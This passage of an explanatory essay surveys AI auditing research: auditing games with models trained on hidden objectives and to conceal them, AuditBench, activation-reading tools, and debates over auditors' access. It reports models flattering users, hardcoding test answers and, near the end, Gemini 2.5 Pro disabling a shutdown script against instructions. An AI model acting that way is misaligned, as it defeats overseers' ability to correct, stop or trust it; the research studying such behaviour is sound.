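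Team 4 never found the cause, and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, such as when the model, asked to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, gave itself an average of 8.5. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out the false explanation that someone had trained each odd habit directly.

Access to the training data seems to have made the biggest difference. Team 3 had the model's weights but in practice only sampled from the model, so the main thing it used that Team 4 lacked was the data. This matters for deciding what outside auditors are allowed to see. The comparison is imperfect because Team 4 also differed in coming from outside Anthropic.

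The case for SAEs is weaker than Team 1's time suggests. The organisers had planned only one team with SAEs. A researcher on that team in New York found the documents before most of the team in California was awake, so the organisers counted that researcher as a separate team, Team 1, and let the others carry on. Team 1 was therefore made a separate team because it had already succeeded. The two teams with SAEs took 1.5 and 31 researcher-hours, and the team without them took 10.

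### Could a search have found it?

After the game, Marks and colleagues tested eight techniques, this time knowing the answer:

| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of the training data | Worked for terms like "AI model", but usually failed for words describing a bias |
| Semantic search, which finds texts with a similar meaning | Often worked for descriptions of a bias, but usually failed for examples of one |
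| Prefill attack | 11% of replies to one prompt mentioned reward models or training on human feedback |
| Getting the model to write as someone other than the assistant | Revealed the biases in 1.2% of conversations where it also wrote the user's part, and in 11.4% of plain-text continuations |
| Inspecting the SAE features most active on an input | A relevant feature ranked between 11th and 51st out of a million on four sample inputs |
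| Finding the SAE features that cause a behaviour | Worked, but only with large changes to the features and sometimes with effects in the wrong direction |
| Inspecting the SAE features for the assistant itself | Two of the 83 features that were almost always active concerned reward-model biases |
| Adding random noise to the activations | Revealed the secret less than 1% of the time |

Marks and colleagues at first thought that Team 1's SAE had revealed hidden knowledge in the model. Then they used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search run by a small open model, which had no access to the model under investigation. One of the invented documents came 20th in the results. Only about one document in 10,000 was invented, so this search would have been enough to solve the game. It was also much simpler than an SAE and needed much less compute. The SAE feature might likewise have been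 responding to any text about the behaviour of AI systems.

SAEs did have an advantage when the auditor had only an example of the odd behaviour. Semantic search fails in that case because a recipe with unwanted chocolate doesn't look much like a study of reward models. But a relevant SAE feature was among the most active when the model answered a question about wedding rings and added the atomic number of gold, another habit it associated with high scores from reward models. This suggests that the SAE captured something about the model's knowledge as well as the wording of the text. Still, the researchers already knew which feature they hoped to see, and it is unclear whether a blind investigator would have tried the same inputs.

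Questioning the model was also a strong competitor. If 11.4% of plain-text continuations reveal the secret, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is

1 − 0.886²⁰ ≈ 91%

However, the prompts behind that figure came from people who knew the answer. An auditor also has to recognise the answer when the model reveals it. Team 3 sampled from the model with an empty prompt and received some text that briefly mentioned the biases, but didn't notice.

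Casper wrote about this game in *EIS XV*, published on 17 March 2025, and in the title he called it a new proof of concept for useful interpretability. That seems right by his own standard. Ten months earlier, in *EIS XIII*, he had complained that nobody had shown SAEs to be "helpful and competitive" for diagnosing and debugging models. The game showed that SAEs could help people who didn't know what they were looking for, on a task that wasn't designed around a known feature. It didn't show that SAEs were competitive, because a search requiring little effort would have done the same job. Marks and colleagues reach much the same view and call for more blind experiments.

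### AuditBench

A game with four teams and one model is too small to establish which tools work best, and people can't play the same game twice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent that could play thousands of times.

They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and presenting code as a complete solution when it only contains the answers to the tests. They trained each behaviour into the open model Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models. Half of the models were trained on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half on documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess. Half of each group were trained to imitate conversations with the confessions removed, and the rest were trained with a tougher method called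 KTO, which also penalised the original confessions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations 16 times on each model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

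Three of the tools worked by prefilling the model's response, having the model write the user's messages, and having it continue plain text, respectively. Each also had a scaffolded version, in which another language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them and gave the results to the investigator. The investigator could supply a hint about what to look for. The table gives success rates across all 56 models.

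| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text continuation | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed only black-box access. Four others used the model's internals. Two of these, SAEs and the logit lens, gave little benefit on any type of model. The other two did better, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. They were another form of steering and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

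Success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been trained into the model. Averaged over all configurations, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with milder secrecy training, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations with tougher secrecy training. On the easier group, the five tools that used model internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the tougher secrecy training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than by chatting alone.

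Scaffolded text continuation has the same weakness. It succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups trained on documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles what those models had been trained on. Given its overall rate of 58.0%, its average on the two groups trained on demonstrations must have been about

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 ≈ 31%

Scaffolded prompting performed best overall but didn't solve the problem, since no method beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group.

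The comparison may also have been a little unfair to the tools that used the model's internals. The investigator could guide the scaffolded tools with a hint, while the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle were each applied to 50 generic prompts. However, Sheshadri and colleagues put a lot of work into filtering the output of the SAE and the oracle, which they say would otherwise have been too long and noisy to use.

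The researchers' best example for SAEs also needs some caution. In it, a model was selectively sceptical about laws to regulate AI. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, where it used features for AI governance and criticism of government to decide what to ask about. But the researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one. The activation oracle and scaffolded text continuation also found the behaviour more often than the SAE did, in 14 and 15 of 16 runs respectively.

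Another behaviour was praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. No tool that used the model's internals uncovered it, but when the model had to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

### The gap between tool and agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Often it did, but the investigator still failed. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

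The investigator often didn't use the tool, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the investigator never tried it. With prefilling, it tended to start the reply with words the model would probably have produced anyway. Scaffolding helped largely because it handled the tool use for the investigator.

A noisy tool can also distract investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that only chatted, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. They identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

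Finally, good evidence doesn't always lead to a good hypothesis. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating. Petri's black-box summaries plainly described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

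This gap is a strong argument for the MIT group's standard. Researchers usually judge a tool by whether its output contains the right information, and several of these tools did well by that measure. Only a full audit tests whether anyone can use the information. But the result also depends on the auditor, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was a fairly small model. A human expert or a stronger agent might have asked the right follow-up questions. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

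### Tools that put activations into words

If investigators struggle to interpret lists of features, a tool that writes sentences might suit them better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on the reward-model game in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which pair an activation verbaliser that describes activations in English with a model that turns the descriptions back into activations. These NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

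In an earlier experiment, Bricken and colleagues had replaced the four teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE if its training data included the invented documents, but failed if it didn't. This fits the suspicion that the SAE was acting as a complicated search engine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both their SAE and their NLA on ordinary text without the documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it had no knowledge of the original game. It investigated the model with different combinations of the SAE, the NLA, conversation and a search of the training data.

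With an NLA, the agent could find the cause without the training data, which the human team without data had failed to do. In a typical successful run, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and read the verbaliser's descriptions of the reply. Some of these descriptions presented the chocolate as an example of "known reward model biases". The SAE didn't reliably help in any combination. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea behind all the habits.

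The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data. But agents that could search only the part containing the invented documents often typed "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately. The NLA didn't help these agents and was almost a distraction. Agents given more data did worse because they expected the fault to come from the later stages of training and looked there first. So the NLA most clearly helps someone who can see inside the model but can't search its training data, or doesn't know where to look.

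This is the best result so far for a tool that reads activations in an auditing game, but it has some weak points. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had been exposed to the documents even though its later training data left them out. It worked when trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, but a version trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't mention reward models. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The old scheme did undervalue such evidence, and they checked the new one against 22 reports marked by hand, but the change still made it easier for their own tool to succeed. They also didn't compare the NLA with the scaffolded prompting that did best in AuditBench.

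Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the verbaliser made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate that didn't fall with training. They advise users to trust general themes over details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. The tool also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to run on whole transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Activation oracles have similar problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends them for complex, open-ended questions but says that even improved versions often hallucinate.

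Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built smaller tests of things an auditor might want to know. In one, the open model Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it answered more accurately from a verbaliser's descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) had therefore brought out knowledge that the model couldn't otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen. Someone who just wanted the answer would do better to use a stronger model, although none will be available when the model under investigation is itself the strongest.

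Longer training didn't always help either. All of Bazzani and Mossing's test scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, some fell, including the score for a book's period, even as the NLA got better at rebuilding activations. The researchers suggest that training replaces information useful to an auditor with information useful for reconstruction.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. NLAs did far better than black-box questioning and came within half a grade point of activation oracles on average. ADL, a simpler method that compares activations before and after the narrow training and needs no training of its own, did better than both NLAs and activation oracles.

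### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. In the reward-model game, documents spelled out the model's hidden objective, whereas an objective that emerges from ordinary training may not appear in any document. The documents were also packed together, so finding one immediately revealed several more. In AuditBench, each behaviour came from brief training on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small part of a model in ways people can easily read, and expect that faults with more diffuse causes may be harder to find.

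Planted behaviours can be unnaturally hard to find too. The researchers in both studies trained their models to resist questioning, whereas a real model with a bad habit might admit it when asked. Nobody knows which type of training best imitates the faults of future models, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many types. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly finds that how well interpretability tools can identify a deliberately planted quirk depends strongly on how it was trained in, so a developer could easily choose, even by accident, a kind of training that makes a tool look good.

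*Would this change your answer?* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, testing three tools that read activations both in auditing games with narrowly trained models and on behaviour nobody had planted. For the unplanted behaviour, a predictor had to say whether a change to a prompt would change what the model did. The tools clearly helped in the games, but on unplanted behaviour they were no better than reading the transcript. The result on unplanted behaviour was the same for both main models and for a third that reasons before answering, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

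One reason may be that the tools describe what a model represents but not what causes its behaviour. When a change to the prompt altered the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly linked cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing found that neither longer training nor a better design improved the NLA's score on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Identifying the cause of a behaviour isn't quite the same task as finding a hidden objective, so the tools could still suggest what to investigate in a real model.

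Anthropic has some evidence of this from its own models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they looked for them.

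Nobody had planted this fault, and the training data confirmed the explanation, so this case is a more realistic success than any of the games. But it doesn't include a baseline. An engineer who saw a model answer English questions in Russian might well have started by checking the training data for English prompts with Russian replies, much as Bob checked the photographs in Casper's parable.

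## The case that auditors need access to model internals

Any tool that reads a model's activations needs access that outsiders rarely have. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell, Marius Hobbhahn (one of the two people who solved Casper's puzzles) and other colleagues argued that audits based on sending inputs and reading outputs miss too much. They noted that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI systems had worked almost entirely this way.

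Casper and colleagues define an audit as a structured evaluation that looks for risks and assesses how well a system meets certain requirements. Governments were writing audits into their plans for regulating AI, often without specifying what auditors should be able to see. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

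### Levels of access

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs | Run test sets, and look for inputs that cause failures by hand or by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word or some of the activations | Guide the search with that information |
| De facto white-box | Can run any process on the model, but can't copy its weights | Search with gradients, alter activations, use interpretability tools and fine-tune |
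| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | All of the above, and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, details of methods and deployment, results of internal tests | Check how the developer built and tested the model, and design better tests |

A gradient measures how much an output would change after a small change to any one number in the input or the network, so a search can use it to choose a direction. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Outside-the-box access is independent of the other levels, because an auditor could have every document about a model and still be unable to run it.

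The most useful idea in the scheme is de facto white-box access, which lets auditors run white-box tests on a model while its weights stay on the developer's computers. Developers fear losing their weights, but auditors need only the test results.

### Why queries fall short

The main argument is that queries can reveal failures, but no practical number of queries can rule them out, because a model has too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of them and have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues cite research in which ordinary tests missed jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and backdoors. The group's own "bullfrog" trojan is another example.

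Black-box auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a commercial chatbot turns down a dangerous request, they may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference would matter a lot if someone stole the model and ran it without the filter.

The results of a black-box audit depend on which inputs the auditor chose, and developers who know the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. A hiring system could pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still be biased in cases the test didn't cover.

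Auditors can also ask a model to explain itself, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations tend not to match their actual reasoning. This warning is fair, but asking can still be useful. In Zhong and colleagues' test with secret rules, asking for a reason worked better than any interpretability tool when the model had learned to explain itself truthfully, though an auditor usually won't know whether a model has learned to do so.

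Their last complaint is that black-box tests do little to help developers fix a model. The tests give the developer examples of a failure, but training the model not to repeat them may leave the cause in place. Several research teams had found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. This limitation should matter more to a developer than to an auditor who only has to decide whether a model passes.

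### What white-box access adds

Gradients make it much easier to find inputs that cause failures, at least in image models, where white-box methods dominate. Casper and colleagues concede that black-box methods are competitive for language models, and that people write some of the most effective prompts by hand. They recommend using both kinds of method because each finds different failures. People and black-box searches often produce natural sentences, while gradient-based searches tend to produce gibberish that nobody would think to try.

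They also point out that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running white-box searches on open models, then trying the resulting attacks on the closed ones. They see this as evidence that many black-box attacks are indirect white-box attacks. The same finding weakens their case a little, because it means auditors can get some of the benefit of white-box methods without the developer's weights.

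With white-box access, auditors can also search for changes to a model's activations that cause harmful behavior, as in latent adversarial training. Some failures may be easier to find this way because activations represent concepts more directly than words or pixels do. If a model behaves well under these changes, auditors have more reason to trust it on inputs they haven't tried. In 2024, most of the evidence for this came from image models.

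Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model normally doesn't show. Developers train models on internet text, then try to suppress the harmful things the models have learned. An auditor can fine-tune the model to check whether the harmful knowledge is still there. This check is especially relevant if outsiders will also be able to fine-tune the model, because the developer releases the weights, sells a fine-tuning service or lets the weights leak.

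The argument for interpretability is less secure. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Querying the model can only produce examples in which it does or doesn't. But if no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, then the model can't be adjusting its answers to that information. Such a finding would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of answers that show none.

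The logic is sound, but the test would rarely give a reassuring result. A model that understands the sentence "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent its meaning somewhere, whether or not it then flatters the user. A probe would then find that meaning, but the auditor would learn very little, because probes can detect information that a model never uses. A failure to find it wouldn't be conclusive either, since the probe itself might be bad.

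They also hoped that a mechanistic understanding would let auditors predict a model's behaviour on whole classes of inputs, and mentioned sparse autoencoders as recent progress. But they acknowledged that nobody could yet explain a leading model in such detail. Later evidence has given this part of the case little support. In AuditBench, the three best tools needed only black-box access.

Most of the other arguments would hold even if every interpretability tool were useless. An auditor doesn't need to know what any neuron does to search with gradients, perturb activations, fine-tune a model or test it without its filters.

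### Documents, data and methods

Outside-the-box access doesn't depend on interpretability either. Reading the training data can help auditors trace a fault to its source. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. In the auditing game with the model that pleased its grader, all three teams with the training data succeeded and the one without it failed.

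A developer's methods can suggest where auditors should look for problems. If an unrepresentative group of people rated a model's answers, for example, the model may have picked up that group's biases. The results of internal tests let auditors concentrate on what the developer hasn't checked. Code and settings save auditors time, because fine-tuning a large model properly can take weeks or months of experimentation that the developer has already done. A developer who must document decisions for an auditor may also take more care over them.

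Auditors may also need the developer's help. After an early audit by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Getting a model to perform near the limit of its abilities is difficult, and the people who built it know most about how to do it. Casper and colleagues recognise that such help could compromise an auditor's independence, and they leave open how a law might require it.

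### An experiment with altered models

A year later, Che, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested part of this argument in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They asked whether evaluators learn more about a model's hidden abilities by altering its weights or activations than by searching for inputs that reveal them.

They applied eight methods of unlearning to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, in this case biological knowledge that someone could misuse. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one that other researchers had released, making 65 in total. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five methods of searching for inputs and six methods of altering the model, and measured the result with a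 multiple-choice biology test.

They scored each unlearning method by how much knowledge it removed and how little else it damaged:

score = (fall in biology accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original biology accuracy − chance)

The original model got 70% of the biology questions right, and guessing would get 25%. The best method reduced accuracy to 26% and lowered general ability by only about 0.01, so its score was

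(0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 0.96

The strongest input search raised this model's accuracy from 26% to 28%, so an auditor limited to queries would have had good reason to think the knowledge was gone. Altering the model raised accuracy to 66%, close to the original level. The alterations used very little data, so they probably uncovered knowledge that was still in the model rather than teaching the model that knowledge again.

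On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input search. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own input search, keeping the details from the researchers defending the models. Fine-tuning matched or beat that search on 60 of the 65.

Che and colleagues also tried to predict how much the most successful input search would recover from each model. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual results when they used the results of four other input searches or alterations, compared with 0.77 when they used input searches alone. This raised the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest improvement.

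Latent adversarial training didn't protect the models. With one unlearning method, accuracy recovered to 57% in the worst case, and to 64% when the researchers combined the method with latent adversarial training.

They repeated the experiment on nine models, most of which other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than input searches, but nine models were too few to establish whether success with one method predicted success with the other.

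All of the models came from one fairly small original. Of the 65, 64 were snapshots from only eight training methods, so they provide less independent evidence for the main result than 65 unrelated models would. Che and colleagues accept that other models may behave differently, and that altering a model may not exploit the same weaknesses as a clever input.

The 66% figure is a realistic measure of the risk if anyone can download the model, and therefore alter it, but it may be far too pessimistic if users can only send the model messages. Che and colleagues recommend treating such figures as cautious estimates, which makes sense for a safety test. But no unlearning method kept accuracy below 36% under the strongest alteration, and the method with the lowest accuracy had left the model barely fluent, so an auditor who rejected every model that did badly on this test would have rejected all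 the usable ones.

This is the best evidence that white-box access helps auditors, and the researchers produced it without interpretability tools. They needed to find out only whether they could recover the model's biology knowledge, not where the model stored it.

### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, examine the minimum access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the design of the model without its weights, and the trained model itself. Auditors can determine conclusively how the model behaves only if they have access to the trained model, because developers could produce many different models from the same data, procedure or design.

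They conclude that auditors should always have at least black-box access to it, and they think this has advantages of its own:

- It exposes the fewest trade secrets and the least private data.
- Auditors can use it before release, and can test situations that haven't come up yet.
- The same test works on systems with different designs, and still works after the developer changes the design. The auditor also needs less technical skill.
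- It is cheap to repeat. To audit a company's human recruiters in the same way, someone would have to gather them all and have them judge a set of applications, and they could hide their real preferences.

On the last point, Cen and Alur write that the results for an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for today's language models, which can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, as Anthropic's probe of Claude Mythos Preview suggested. The guarantee also depends on the developer giving the auditor the same system it gives everyone else.

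The two papers' positions are closer than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access isn't always enough, because it reveals nothing about what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 began to count emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. This amplified emotional content, and the company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Someone who had audited the ranking formula earlier might have made the company justify it.

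Cen and Alur suggest deciding how much further access to give auditors by treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, much as a court does, and sets an acceptable risk of wrongly rejecting it. One can then work out what evidence the test needs and whether queries can provide it.

Suppose that a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a chatbot fails on fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary requests. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the probability of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen requests would be 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

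n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

So 30,000 requests without a failure would be enough, and an auditor can easily send that many. But the result would apply only to ordinary requests. The auditor would learn almost nothing from it about what a determined attacker could find among the 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

Queries are well suited to measuring how a system treats typical cases, such as whether a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates, which New York City has required employers to check since 2023. White-box tests are more valuable when auditors are concerned about the worst a system could do. Casper and colleagues worry mainly about such worst cases, while many of Cen and Alur's examples involve typical behaviour.

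### Leaks, trade secrets and cost

A developer who gives auditors access to a model risks a leak, which could destroy a commercial advantage or put a dangerous system in the hands of people who would misuse it. The law sometimes protects developers' secrets. The risk assessment rules in California's privacy act, for instance, don't require a business to divulge trade secrets. Outside-the-box access raises the same concern because it can reveal the training procedure, which Cen and Alur think may be a commercial AI system's most valuable intellectual property.

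Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. The technical safeguard is an interface that lets auditors run white-box tests remotely. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without giving them its weights. Alternatively, auditors could develop their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests for the developer to run on the real model and data.

Such an interface needs careful design, because hiding the weights doesn't always protect them. Suppose it conceals a weight w but shows the activation a that feeds into it and the product wa. If a is 0.5 and wa is 0.3, then w must be 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. With enough such numbers, someone could rebuild the model, but revealing a small share of the weights would probably be harmless. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over particular requests, and admit that nobody yet knows how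 to make an interface flexible, comprehensive and secure at the same time.

The physical safeguard is to bring auditors to the developer's premises and let them work in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities. Working on site would allow more flexible tests than an interface, but auditors would have to travel, and they might have weaker reasons than employees to keep the company's secrets.

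Legal safeguards could discourage auditors from leaking what they learn. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements, are trained to handle sensitive information and work under contracts that limit how they use it. In the United States they must also follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest, and government agencies can punish those who don't. Casper and colleagues think that, under similar rules, AI auditors would be no more likely to leak than a developer's own staff. They might even be less likely to, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their rivals.

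These remedies answer the objection about leaks fairly well, at least for a small number of trusted auditors, but they do less to address cost. White-box searches can use less computation than black-box ones, but they require skilled people, and looking for faults in someone else's model may not be profitable. Early audits relied largely on private funding. Cen and Alur's argument for cheap, standard tests is strongest where a regulator has to check thousands of ordinary systems, and much weaker for a few leading models that are very expensive to build.

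### What outside auditors get now

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to what the MIT group asked for. Developers can choose to sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks commit to having independent outsiders evaluate those models, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The code lists activations and gradients among the things evaluators may need, where appropriate, but developers have considerable room to decide when access is appropriate, and outsiders get no general right to the weights.

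In the United States, the most extensive outside work has come from voluntary arrangements between METR and Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other private material. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, again with the unredacted text. The 2024 paper calls this kind of access outside-the-box.

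Anthropic went further that autumn. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), this meant six people working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. The arrangement closely resembles the physical safeguard that Casper and colleagues had proposed, and Anthropic's reason was also similar. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, but evaluators can study that information and publish their conclusions.

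The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about 15 interviews over eleven weeks and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

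None of the evidence on that list consists of weights or activations, and METR hardly needed them to answer this question. Even with "employee-like access", METR's staff may not have been able to use them, because an AI company has good reason to keep its weights from most employees. The assessment is therefore a strong example of outside-the-box access, but it isn't evidence that auditors now have white-box access.

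METR's access did allow it to disagree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove any private information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers progress faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose where they depended on missing evidence. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less access when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,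 working only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, but it made no redactions, so the public could read it in full.

Other companies have promised outside audits too. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed a White House accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord's subjects include internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will each hire an external auditor by 31 December.

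None of the five commitments with deadlines specifies what the auditors will be able to see, so access to weights or activations isn't guaranteed. The commitments also don't set a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that only queries its models or only reads its policies.

The companies will also choose their own auditors. Casper and colleagues warned that companies that do so may shop around for lenient ones, as bond issuers have done with credit rating agencies. They added that a poor audit can be worse than none if it makes people trust a system they shouldn't. Better access wouldn't solve this problem. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of METR's new arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

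Casper and colleagues asked auditors to at least disclose their access and methods, so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. METR describes its access in its reviews of Anthropic. The commitments with deadlines don't require the new auditors to do the same.

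## How far researchers and developers have adopted the standard

Outside auditors need a developer's permission to look inside a model, but the developer's own researchers can decide how to judge their tools. When Casper made his criticisms in 2023, researchers seldom compared an interpretability tool with a simpler method on a practical task. Since then, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned to practical safety problems. There is stronger evidence that their aims have changed than that their tools now outperform the alternatives.

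### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

In September 2025 the podcast host Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda, who had helped found mechanistic interpretability, thought its most ambitious vision was "probably dead". That December, Nanda's team at DeepMind set out a different approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped aiming to reverse engineer neural networks completely and would judge its progress by practical tests.

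Under the new approach, researchers first choose a distant goal that would help make very capable AI safe, such as finding hidden goals in future systems. They then choose a proxy task, a test on today's models that should show whether they are getting closer. For hidden goals, this could be an auditing game. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning and training a probe. They develop more complicated methods only if these fail.

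The team had already worked this way on a case of apparent disobedience. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut it down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They stopped there without examining the model's activations, so although they had the skills of Alice in Casper's gorilla parable, they used Bob's method.

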